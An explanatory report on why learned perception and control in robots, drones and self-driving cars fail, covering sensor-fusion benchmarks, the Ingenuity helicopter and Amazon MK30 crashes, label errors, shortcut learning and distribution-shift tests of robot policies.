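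In published tests of detectors that combine lidar and cameras, lidar problems generally reduced accuracy more than camera problems. *MSC-Bench* found that losing cameras or camera frames had little effect by itself, but accuracy fell sharply when the lidar data resembled that of a different lidar model, with or without a camera failure. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) likewise found that corrupted lidar data reduced accuracy much more than corrupted camera data in every detector it tested. These detectors depend heavily on lidar, so their cameras are a weaker backup than they appear.

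Developers are trying to make detectors less dependent on having both camera and lidar data intact. *SB-BEVFusion* adds a module that can work with either sensor alone. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) corrects damaged camera and lidar data before an existing detector combines them, without changing the detector. Such methods can make better use of the remaining data, but they cannot recover an object that neither sensor registered.

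### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Robotaxi companies disagree about whether a vehicle needs sensors other than cameras. Tesla's driving software relies on cameras, while Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar.

Supporters of camera-only sensing argue that roads are designed for human eyes. Cameras are cheap and record the colours, signs and brake lights that drivers use. A company can fit them to every car it sells and collect a lot of training data. Using fewer types of sensor also means fewer calibrations to maintain and fewer conflicting readings to resolve. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that when radar and vision data conflict, the software has to choose which to use. The false 20-metre lidar reading above shows the danger of choosing wrongly, because the camera alone would have given the right answer.

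Software must infer distance from a camera image, and the inference can fail on an unfamiliar object. Lidar measures distance directly, even in the dark, and radar works in fog. Adding lidar or radar can therefore protect against failures that more cameras would not prevent, because fog or darkness affects all the cameras together.

Much of the dispute is about why cameras fail. More training data may fix a detector that misses an object visible in the image, but it cannot restore information lost when glare pushes pixels to their maximum value. A camera-only car can still respond safely by slowing down if its software detects the problem. NHTSA has investigated how well Tesla's software detects such problems.

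The benchmarks give mixed evidence for adding a second type of sensor. Detectors that combine cameras and lidar perform almost as well when a camera fails, but their heavy reliance on lidar shows that a second type of sensor can create a new weak point. None of the combined detectors in these tests uses radar, which is the strongest candidate in fog. The argument for a second type of sensor seems strongest for robots that must keep moving in poor visibility, and weaker for those that can safely stop.

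An extra sensor helps only if it measures the quantity in doubt. Ingenuity had an altimeter and inertial sensors as well as its camera, but only the camera could correct its estimate of sideways speed. On at least two flights the camera data was unreliable, which left the helicopter with no reliable way to correct that estimate.

### Ingenuity's sixth and last flights

On 22 May 2021, the Ingenuity helicopter was flying 10 metres above Mars at 4 metres a second, near the end of a 150-metre leg, when it began to tilt back and forth. The oscillations exceeded 20 degrees and continued for most of the remaining flight. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, traces them to a glitch about 54 seconds after take-off, when the system that delivered camera images to the navigation software lost one image. Every later image arrived with the wrong time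 stamp.

The software used each image's time stamp to predict where known features on the ground should appear. It compared this prediction with where the features appeared in the image and used the difference to correct its estimates of position, velocity and tilt. When a time stamp was wrong, the software made its prediction for the wrong moment and corrected for errors that did not exist.

Even a small timing error can have a large effect. Images arrive 30 times a second, and if a time stamp is wrong by the interval between two of them, a helicopter flying at 4 metres a second has moved 13 centimetres in that time. The software treats those 13 centimetres as an error in its own estimate, and it repeats the mistake 30 times a second. Tilting makes the error worse, because a camera at a height of 10 metres that swings at 30 degrees a second shifts its view of the ground by about 17 centimetres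 in the same interval.

Ingenuity still landed within about 5 metres of its target, which Grip credits to two design choices. Engineers had given the flight controller enough margin to stay stable despite substantial errors, including timing errors. They had also programmed the helicopter to ignore camera images in the final phase of its descent, to keep the motion estimate smooth. Once it stopped using the images, the oscillations ended and it touched down at the intended speed.

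On Flight 72, in January 2024, the sand had so little texture that the software ran out of features to track about a second after the descent began. Ignoring the camera briefly had helped on Flight 6, but this time the camera could not provide reliable corrections for most of the descent, which was long enough for errors in the velocity estimate to grow.

Grip told SpaceNews that steep local slopes may have contributed. This is plausible because the software assumed flat ground when it converted pixels into metres. If a slope makes the assumed distance to the ground 20 per cent too large, the estimated speed is also 20 per cent too large.

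NASA JPL gives a likely sequence for the damage. The helicopter hit the side of a sand ripple while moving sideways at high speed, and the impact made it pitch and roll. The sudden rotation overloaded all four blades, which snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The unbalanced rotor then shook so violently that the rest of one blade tore off, and the resulting demand for power cut communications. Investigators had flight data and later photographs but no flight recorder to recover, and they say other scenarios also fit the evidence.

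Ingenuity apparently navigated without a trained model on either flight. On Flight 6, the fault was in image delivery, before the navigation software applied its hand-written matching rules. A learned vision system that received the same wrong time stamps could have made the same kind of error.

### The Amazon MK30 crashes

Two Amazon delivery drones fell during tests in Oregon on 16 December 2024 after acting on a wrong height measurement. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's finding that the probable cause was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) quotes a further NTSB statement that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down".

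The role of rain is less certain. Bloomberg's report on the crashes, reprinted by SupplyChainBrain, links the false readings to light rain, but FLYING says the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area. DroneDJ reports that the update had increased the sensors' sensitivity. The NTSB did not mention rain in its probable cause. Its record lists conditions suitable for flying by sight, which can include light rain.

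Rain could produce such an error. When a drone is 66 metres up, a lidar echo from the ground takes about 0.44 microseconds to return, while an echo from a raindrop half a metre below the drone takes about 0.003. More sensitive software might accept the weak early echo and report a height of half a metre. No published finding confirms that this happened. Amazon has separately acknowledged that dust around Phoenix could, in "extremely rare cases", lead to inaccurate altitude data.

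In the crashes, a false height from the lidar was enough to stop the MK30's motors. Amazon had built the drone without the two "squat switches" used on the earlier MK27, metal prongs that pressed in when the drone touched the ground. According to one of three unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, the MK27's software confirmed a landing only when two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading could not stop the motors unless a switch was also wrong, and neither rain nor dust in the lidar's beam would press a switch.

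The three people said that such a backup might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and rejected the assumption that the old system would have prevented the accidents. The NTSB's published probable cause does not mention the switches, so it does not settle whether they would have prevented the crashes. Amazon says it has since combined several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading cannot cause a crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved changes to the altitude-sensing system in March 2025.

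Two drones failing within four minutes of each other shows that an identical machine can be a poor backup. If both run the same faulty update in the same conditions, the second is likely to fail as the first did.

DroneDJ says the MK30 relies solely on camera-based vision, but its own account of the drone's lidar contradicts this, so the MK30 is a poor test of camera-only sensing. Public accounts do not establish which parts of the drone's software were learned. The drone uses computer vision to look for obstacles and clear landing spots, and engineers usually train models for this task. The lidar measures height by timing reflected light, which requires no training, and the MK27 confirmed a landing by a simple vote. Amazon has declined to describe the MK30's altitude system, and the NTSB's published finding does not indicate that the update changed a trained model.

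## Gaps and errors in the training data

A trained model can fail on perfect sensor readings if its training examples were flawed. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the answers in the data, including the wrong ones. The model may also match correct answers by relying on something that merely happens to accompany them. Ordinary testing often misses both problems, because developers usually test on a held-back part of the same data, which has the same flaws.

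### Wrong and missing labels

Object detectors usually learn from images or lidar scans in which annotators have drawn boxes around the objects. Training penalises the detector for reporting an object where there is no box. If the annotators skipped a distant pedestrian, the detector learns to treat that pedestrian as background.

Inconsistent labels can make a detector miss more objects than the annotators missed. For example, annotators might box only 40 per cent of the distant pedestrians in a dataset, with nothing in the images to distinguish these from the rest. Under the usual loss function, the network does best by giving every distant pedestrian a score of 0.4. If the software discards detections that score below 0.5, it misses all of them.

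For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers relabel several public datasets to measure how many labels were missing. At least 11 people judged the class of each object. In KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes, the number of labelled objects rose by 60 per cent, from 39,597 to 63,348. In Cityscapes, another street dataset, it rose by 5 per cent. Missing boxes were the most common error in both, and wrong classes were rare.

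The KITTI figure should be read with caution because the new count includes objects in regions that the original annotators marked "don't care". A stricter count covers only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class the workers largely agreed on. By that count, missing boxes amount to 2.4 per cent of the original total and badly placed boxes to 5.5 per cent. Smaller objects can still matter. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall appears less than 40 pixels high beyond about 43 metres, and a vehicle at 90 km/h may need 65 metres to stop.

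When scored against the new KITTI labels, RT-DETR-L, which was trained on the original ones, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 in average precision. Two other detectors trained on the original labels also lost more than half their scores. Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects from text prompts, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that the detectors trained on KITTI had become biased towards its original labels. Differences in how tightly people drew the boxes may explain part of the drop. On Cityscapes, all six detectors scored between 2 and 10 points higher with the new labels.

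Labels for moving objects can also be misplaced, because an annotator may fit the box to points from one moment while the dataset gives the box the time stamp of another. A car at 30 metres a second moves about 3 metres while a typical spinning lidar completes one scan. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, examined 10 sequences from each of three driving datasets and found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place. The errors were mostly along the direction of travel and grew with speed. They were as large for nearby objects as for distant ones.

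Adding random errors of similar size to the test labels of one dataset, Argoverse 2, lowered the average precision of a detector called VoxelNeXt from 30.5 to 26.0. That drop is about twice VoxelNeXt's 2.3-point lead over an earlier detector, FSD, so label errors of this size could change which detector appears better. The 10 Argoverse 2 sequences studied had the fastest traffic, though, so typical errors are probably smaller.

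Both studies measure the effect of label errors on test scores, but only suggest the effect on training. Neither retrained detectors on corrected labels to see how much detection or driving would improve. The same error often affects both training and testing. A detector that learns to place fast cars a metre too far forward will score well on a test whose boxes have the same error. The robot data in both studies comes only from road vehicles.

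Software can find only some of these errors. Penquitt and colleagues listed a detector's most confident detections that had no matching label. On KITTI, the list included 62 per cent of the label errors, and 57 per cent of its items were real errors. On Cityscapes, the figures were 44 and 28 per cent. Three methods designed to find label errors did worse overall.

### Rare objects

Some objects are missing from the data because the people collecting it never came across them. If one scene in 100,000 contains an overturned lorry, a dataset of 100,000 independent scenes has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. If the dataset contains one, getting that scene wrong lowers a model's accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points, so the lorry has little effect on training or on an average test score. Collecting 100 examples at random would take about 10 million scenes. Developers can get them sooner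 by searching for such scenes or staging them.

A similar gap occurs when a dataset includes common objects but rarely shows them in certain combinations. For example, it may contain thousands of pedestrians and thousands of empty roads but few pedestrians away from a crossing, so the model can learn to rely on the crossing instead of the pedestrian.

### Features that predict the answer by coincidence

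Suppose half the scenes in a dataset contain a pedestrian. A painted crossing appears in 95 per cent of those scenes and in 5 per cent of the others. A model that reports a pedestrian whenever it detects a crossing is right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Now suppose the model can also recognise a pedestrian's shape, but only with 90 per cent reliability. If the two cues err independently, an ideal classifier weights each by the logarithm of its odds of being right:

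$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94 \ \text{(crossing)}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.20 \ \text{(shape)}$$

The crossing has the larger weight, so it decides every case in which the two disagree.

| What the model uses | Accuracy on the training data | Accuracy when crossings and pedestrians are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 90% | 90% |
| Crossing only | 95% | 50% |
| Both, ideally weighted | 95% | 50% |

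Relying on the crossing raises the model's score by 5 points in training but lowers it by 40 when pedestrians and crossings no longer appear together. Even in the training data, the model misses all 25 pedestrians who are away from a crossing. It would also score about 95 per cent on held-back scenes from the same source, so testing on them would not reveal the problem.

If 95 per cent of the training scenes with pedestrians have crossings, a model may learn to treat a crossing as a sign of a pedestrian. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The crossing would carry no information if 95 per cent of the scenes without pedestrians also had one. How much the model relies on the crossing also depends on how clearly it can detect the pedestrian. With a shape detector that was 97 per cent reliable, the ideal classifier would rely on the shape rather than the crossing, so a shortcut is more likely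 to decide the answer when an object is distant or partly hidden and its shape is harder to detect.

Real networks can rely on a shortcut even when a perfect cue is available. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained a Franka robot arm to take a book off a shelf. The arm had to pull the book out horizontally if it stood alone and vertically if another book lay on top. The 120 demonstrations included 60 of a lone book against a white background, 20 of a stacked book against white, and 40 of a stacked book against a dark background. In tests against white, the policy succeeded in 11 of 25 trials. It often pulled horizontally when a second book lay on top, making that book fall.

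The stacked book indicated the right movement in every demonstration, while a white background went with the horizontal pull in only 75 per cent. An ideal classifier would have ignored the background, but the network did not, possibly because a background fills much more of the image than a book does.

### Causal confusion: braking because the brake light is on

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. The policy can learn a shortcut based on a misleading feature that results from the demonstrator's own action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduces the problem with two imagined driving networks. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both closely match the human driver's recorded actions,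 but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

Suppose a driver brakes for two seconds while a camera takes 10 images a second, and the brake light turns on and off one image after the brake does. A network that brakes whenever the light is on is right in 19 of the 20 braking images. It is wrong in the first one, when a pedestrian needs the car to brake, and in the first image after the driver releases the brake. When the network drives, nobody else presses the brake, so the light stays off and the car does not brake.

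The light is on in 20 images, and the driver is braking in 19 of them. This gives

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.95, \qquad P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = P(\text{brake})$$

In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a road hazard is the hidden common cause that makes the driver brake and turns on the brake light. A network trained on recordings learns the probability that the driver brakes when the light is on, $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$. Safe driving requires $P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$, the probability that the driver brakes when someone switches the light on regardless of the brake, which would not change what the driver does.

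de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulated control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In the game Pong, the policy with this extra information predicted held-back demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite another group's driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not, but covered only 54 per cent of the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied widely, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

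One remedy is to test which inputs cause the expert's actions. Researchers can train one network that works with any combination of inputs, so that each combination gives a different version of the driver. They then either ask the expert what to do in situations where the versions disagree, or let the versions act and compare the results. The second option is hard to use on a public road because some versions will drive badly.

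Follow-up research found the problem beyond dashboard lights. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes policies that repeat their previous action because demonstrators usually do the same thing from one moment to the next. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) addresses the related "inertia problem", in which a car that has stopped tends to stay stopped. Removing past observations from the input prevents this copying but also removes useful information, such as how fast other cars are moving.

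### Shortcuts in general-purpose robot policies

General-purpose robot policies learn many tasks from pooled data and usually take camera images and a written instruction as input. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three such policies in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, and all three went to pick up a Coke can instead. The policies had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes. The spoon task came from one part of the collection and the can task only from another, so a policy could predict the task from how the scene looked, without using the instruction.

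Xing and colleagues then reproduced the problem on a physical AgileX PIPER arm. They fine-tuned π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets, on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position, object and instruction. When they swapped the camera positions, the policy often performed the task it had learned from that view, and it succeeded in only 20 per cent of trials. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success to 75 per cent and eliminated the shortcut. The added data broke the link between camera position and task, even though it did not contain the swapped combinations. Generating the missing views with software, without new demonstrations, raised success to 55 per cent.

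They also give a formula for how strongly the data links a relevant factor, such as the task, to an irrelevant one, such as the camera position. For two equally weighted sets with no tasks or camera positions in common, the normalised mutual information is

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where 0 means that the factors are unrelated and 1 means that each determines the other. $C$ is the total variety of tasks and camera positions within the two sets, measured in bits. With one task and one camera position per set, $C = 0$ and $\bar{I} = 1$. With four equally common tasks and four equally common positions in each set, $C = 8$ and $\bar{I}$ falls to a third. The camera position still identifies the set, however, so variety within each set weakens the shortcut without removing it. Overlap between the sets, such as the third object provides, can break the link.

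Variety can even make the problem worse. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. The success rate of a smaller policy, MiniVLA, fell to zero on unfamiliar pairings of task and camera position.

Researchers were still working on these shortcuts in 2026. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes robustness to irrelevant visual details as an unresolved problem in pretrained robot policies. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports that performance dropped less under changed cameras, lighting and backgrounds after the network was trained to predict something different. This suggests that better data is not the only remedy.

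### Poor and contradictory demonstrations

Demonstrations can conflict even when each one succeeds. If half the demonstrators steer left around a post and half steer right, a policy trained to minimise squared error learns the average and drives into the post. Many newer robots use a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement. It can steer left or right without averaging the two, but it can also reproduce an unreliable method that some demonstrators used.

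Agia and colleagues tested a policy trained to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf with a Franka arm. In 80 of the training demonstrations the arm slid the bin into place, and in 40 it first picked the bin up and repositioned it. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The policy slid the bin every time and failed all 25 trials. After the researchers changed the balance of the demonstrations, it succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of trials.

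The researchers ran the trained policy, recorded which attempts succeeded, and chose demonstrations by estimating how much each had contributed to success or failure. On the bookshelf task, this method raised success from 44 to 84 per cent with about half the demonstrations. With only 25 trials, each rate is uncertain by roughly 15 to 20 points, but the 40-point improvement is much larger than that. Selecting demonstrations for smoothness or consistency helped much less on these two tasks, because it favoured demonstrations of sliding the bin and pulling the book horizontally.

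Flawless demonstrations can also leave a gap in the training data. If the arm never drops anything in training, the policy has no example of how to recover, and one slip can lead to others. Yet adding clumsy demonstrations may not help. For a rope-tying task, Agia and colleagues used 160 demonstrations in four quality tiers, with retries and recoveries in the lower tiers. Selecting more of the cleaner demonstrations improved the success rate. The lower tiers also varied in pace, so the experiment does not show whether the recoveries themselves lowered the success rate.

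Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, also use the robot's own attempts to filter its training data. They train a classifier to tell successful attempts from failed ones, then remove demonstrations that resemble the failures. This raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points. Agia and colleagues built and tested their own version, in which the classifier appeared to associate the bookshelf failures with the stacked book instead of the white background. Removing demonstrations on that basis would strengthen the shortcut.

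### More data or better-chosen data

Collecting more data is most justified for rare objects, because a model cannot learn to recognise lorries if none appear in its training data. More data also averages out random labelling mistakes. In some of the tasks that de Haan and colleagues tested, policies with the misleading extra input caught up after many more demonstrations, but in others they never did.

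More of the same data does little to correct a shortcut. In the pedestrian example, doubling the dataset to 2,000 scenes doubles the number of exceptions from 50 to 100, but the crossing still predicts the correct label 95 per cent of the time. Adding 56 exceptions to the original 1,000 scenes, half of them pedestrians away from crossings and half empty crossings, would bring the crossing's reliability just below 90 per cent. An ideal classifier would then rely on the shape. A real network might need more exceptions. The third object in the π0 experiment worked on the same principle.

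Collecting more data also does not remove systematic labelling errors, since annotators who follow the same instructions will skip the same objects. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a comparable result for robots that learn what people want from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Across three tasks, the robots' models still confused causes with coincidences after large numbers of comparisons.

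Pretraining on a large dataset does not reliably solve the problem either. Agia and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a pretrained model, on the rope and bin demonstrations, and it could not do the tasks reliably until they removed the harmful demonstrations.

Selection also has limits. In simulated tests by the same researchers, a policy trained on fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations for a difficult two-armed task outperformed the standard published version, and 15 per cent of the data was enough for an easy lifting task. But on a third task, of moderate difficulty, removing almost any demonstration reduced success.

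Human ratings were an unreliable guide to which demonstrations to remove, since discarding the lowest-rated ones first reduced success on two of the three tasks. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) reports a score that retains highly rated demonstrations better than the method used by Agia and colleagues, but retaining them does not guarantee a more successful robot. Developers still must train and test the policy to find out how much data they can safely remove.

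## Environments that differ from the training data

A model trained on accurate, well-chosen data can still fail when the robot works in conditions the data does not cover. A delivery drone trained only on recordings from sunny days may have to fly at night or with worn motors. The harm depends on what has changed and whether the robot's task relies on it.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let $x$ be the model's input, such as an image, and $y$ the correct answer. The training data follows a joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

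$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

Researchers distinguish shifts by which factor changes. Sinha and colleagues illustrate the three main kinds with their imagined delivery drone.

In a covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. For example, engineers might train the drone's vision model on daytime images and then fly at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same at night, so a perfect model would be just as accurate. A real model may do badly because it had few night images to learn from.

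In a label shift, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x \mid y)$ does not, as when a pedestrian detector is used in a country with more pedestrians than its training data. Suppose a certain blurred shape appears in 30 per cent of images with a pedestrian and 5 per cent of images without one. If 10 per cent of the training images contain a pedestrian, an image with the shape has a 0.4 probability of containing one. If the share in the new country is 40 per cent, the correct probability is 0.8. A detector that still outputs 0.4 and discards anything below 0.5 will miss these pedestrians.

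In a concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so an answer that used to be correct becomes wrong. A drone may use a learned model to predict how it will move after a motor command. As the motors wear, the same command produces less thrust, and the old training data becomes misleading. The change can also be sudden, such as when the drone picks up a new parcel whose weight the model does not observe.

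One event can cause several shifts. Snow changes what a robotaxi's cameras record, which is a covariate shift. It also lengthens the stopping distance at a given speed, which is a concept shift for a model that predicts braking.

### How an average can hide a collapse

Average accuracy gives little weight to rare conditions. The invented figures below compare two versions of a detector on the same test images.

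| Condition | Share of images | Accuracy, version A | Accuracy, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Clear night | 9% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Fog at night | 1% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| All images | 100% | 98.1% | 98.2% |

Version B has the higher average even though it fails on every foggy night image, so a developer who compared only the averages would choose it.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports results for a model that flags toxic online comments. The model's average accuracy was 92.2 per cent, but its lowest accuracy for any demographic group examined was 56.0 per cent.

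The gap matters more for a robot, because its inputs come in long runs of similar conditions. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers usually shuffle training images from many trips and kinds of weather, but a vehicle may encounter only one kind of weather on a given trip. Version A gets about one image in 54 wrong on average, but on a foggy night it gets most images wrong for the whole journey.

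### Why a network can be confident and wrong

Many classifiers convert their internal scores $z_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network's probabilities always add up to 1 across the classes it was trained to recognize, so unless the designers add an "unknown" class, the network can't assign any probability to an object being something else.

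Suppose a network chooses between "clear road" and "obstacle", and scores of 2 and 0 give an 88 per cent probability of a clear road. If a pale tarpaulin lies across the lane and triggers the network's road features twice as strongly as tarmac does, the scores become 4 and 0, and the probability rises to 98 per cent. Training corrects the scores only for inputs in the training data, so it does not necessarily bring them closer together for an unfamiliar object.

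Developers can calibrate a network by adjusting its confidence to match how often it is right. Sinha and colleagues note that calibration is hard to preserve under distribution shift, so a monitor that relies on the network's confidence may miss the cases it is meant to detect.

### Changes in pixels and changes in the task

A large change in an image may have no effect on the correct action. Repainting the wall behind a robot arm changes thousands of pixels, but the arm must still make the same movement to pick up a cup. Turning the camera by 5 degrees may leave the image looking almost the same, but a policy trained on the old view would then misjudge the position of a cup one metre away by about 9 centimetres, enough for the gripper to miss.

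*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested in simulation w²VLA, a vision-language-action policy (a robot policy built on models of images and text). Changes in lighting, background and sensor noise lowered its success rate by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, but moving the camera lowered it by 78.8 points, to 9.8 per cent.

One explanation, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), is that many policies output movements in fixed world coordinates, so a different camera view or starting pose changes the relation between the image and the movement the arm needs. A moved camera can act as a concept shift, because the same image now requires a different action. A policy could avoid this by working out the camera's position from the image, but training does little to teach it how if the camera never moves.

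In an older example from driving data, changes in time of day and location did little harm. Koh and colleagues trained a model on BDD100K, a large set of dashboard images, to identify which of nine categories, such as cars and pedestrians, appeared in each image. Accuracy was 87.1 per cent on a mix of day and night images and 89.7 per cent on images taken outside daytime. A model trained on New York images scored 87.9 per cent there and 86.9 per cent in California.

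Koh and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy to reveal a drop in performance. A model can detect that a car is present at night from its tail lights, but drawing an accurate box around the car is harder, and other researchers had found that performance on such tasks drops at night. Also, about half of the training images were not taken in daytime, so darkness was not new to the model.

The WILDS benchmark includes only datasets in which a shift from the training data substantially reduced model performance, so it leaves out the driving data. WILDS therefore cannot be used to estimate how often such shifts harm a model. None of its ten datasets comes from a robot.

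### Judging the whole robot over three timescales

Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge how unfamiliar data affects the whole robot. A drone may still fly safely if its detector misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar species, but it may crash if the detector misses a nearby tree.

Robot failures on unfamiliar data can be studied at three timescales, the shortest of which is a single decision. A fast drone may have no time to recover from one missed obstacle, and it must choose some action even when its software has detected that the input is unfamiliar. The fallback action also needs to suit the surroundings, since an emergency landing on a busy road creates a new danger.

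The second timescale is a whole task or journey, where errors from the same cause tend to occur together. A drone may tolerate an occasional missed detection but not ten in a row. The robot can also influence how unfamiliar its inputs become, for example by avoiding sharp manoeuvres where it has little data on how it will respond.

The longest timescale covers repeated use, data collection and retraining. A small drone cannot store everything it records, so its developers must decide what to keep. Sinha and colleagues warn against saving data only after an incident, because a reliable robot rarely fails outright even if its learned components often make errors. Data saved only after incidents would omit most of these errors.

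### Perturbation tests of robot policies

Researchers test robot policies for these weaknesses by changing one part of a simulated scene at a time. Many start from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle in a basket. LIBERO's ordinary test tasks differ from its training tasks only by tiny changes in where objects start, so a high score there is weak evidence that a policy can handle new conditions.

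*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies with seven kinds of change. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for three of them.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
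| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Changes to the camera viewpoint and starting pose reduced success the most overall. Six of the ten policies succeeded in fewer than 17 per cent of attempts after the camera moved, and none exceeded 51 per cent from a new starting pose. The changes range from turning the camera by 2 degrees to doubling its distance from the scene, although Fei and colleagues call them "modest".

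A second camera on the arm's wrist made OpenVLA-OFT less sensitive to a changed viewpoint. Its success rate fell by 37.4 points, compared with 78.5 points for a version without the wrist camera. The tests moved only the external camera, so the wrist view stayed close to the policy's training data.

The small effect of rewording the instructions was misleading because it reflected another case of shortcut learning. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and policies often went for the original object.

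The researchers also tested pairs of changes. Two changes that individually reduce the success rate to 80 and 70 per cent of its original value would together reduce it to 56 per cent if their effects were independent. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than such calculations predict, so tests of single changes can overestimate how well a robot will cope with several at once.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports even larger losses. OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5 all succeeded in over 90 per cent of the standard tasks, but success often fell to zero when the researchers moved the objects or changed the task. π0.5 did better than the others in one group of tasks, with 38 per cent success after the objects were moved.

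The policies' movements suggest that they had memorised the positions of objects. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed on nothing. When they put a can of soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. A policy that could put a bowl on a stove, and could separately turn the stove on, failed when given one instruction to do both.

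*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to 22 disturbances of the robot's sensors, instructions, movements and surroundings. Seven policies succeeded in 79 to 97 per cent of undisturbed attempts, but in 40 to 63 per cent of disturbed ones. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most, to an average of 33 per cent of each policy's undisturbed rate. Errors in the reported position of the gripper came next, at 39 per cent.

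The policies differed in how they failed as a disturbance grew stronger, which a test at a single strength would not show. Under motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5 per cent of its normal success at the mildest level, 28.6 per cent at the middle level and 2.2 per cent at the strongest. Another policy, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68 per cent at all three levels. When the instruction contained distracting text, OpenVLA-OFT almost always failed, even at the mildest level.

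Newer policies do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8 per cent, and 96.2 per cent from changed starting poses. Its policy succeeds in only 60.9 per cent of attempts with a moved camera and 58.4 per cent with a changed layout. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, which expresses movements relative to the local scene, reaches 69.7 per cent with a moved camera.

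*RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another policy, ABot-M0, scored 96.75 per cent on standard LIBERO and, without extra training, 80.03 per cent on LIBERO-Plus. Starting pose and camera viewpoint were again its weakest categories. The paper cautions that the categories differ in difficulty, so a lower score in one does not prove that the policy is inherently more sensitive to that kind of change.

### Physical robots in unfamiliar places

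*π0.5* (2025) reports tests of the π0.5 model on mobile robots in three real homes that were absent from its training data. It says the robots consistently succeeded at putting items in drawers, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink. The scores give credit for partial work, so a robot that puts half the dishes in the sink gets about 50 per cent. The robots still failed on unfamiliar drawer handles, their own arms could block their view of a spill they were meant to wipe, and they sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly.

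This success is consistent with π0.5's failures in LIBERO-PRO. For the home tests, the developers trained the policy on about 400 hours of mobile robot data from roughly 100 homes, plus data from other robots and the web. Fine-tuning for LIBERO uses a much narrower set of scenes.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measured the drop in performance more directly, in a smaller experiment where a physical arm had to pick a carrot off a moving conveyor. The initial policy succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts under familiar conditions but only 8 of 25 under unfamiliar ones, such as a carrot near the edge of the arm's reach.

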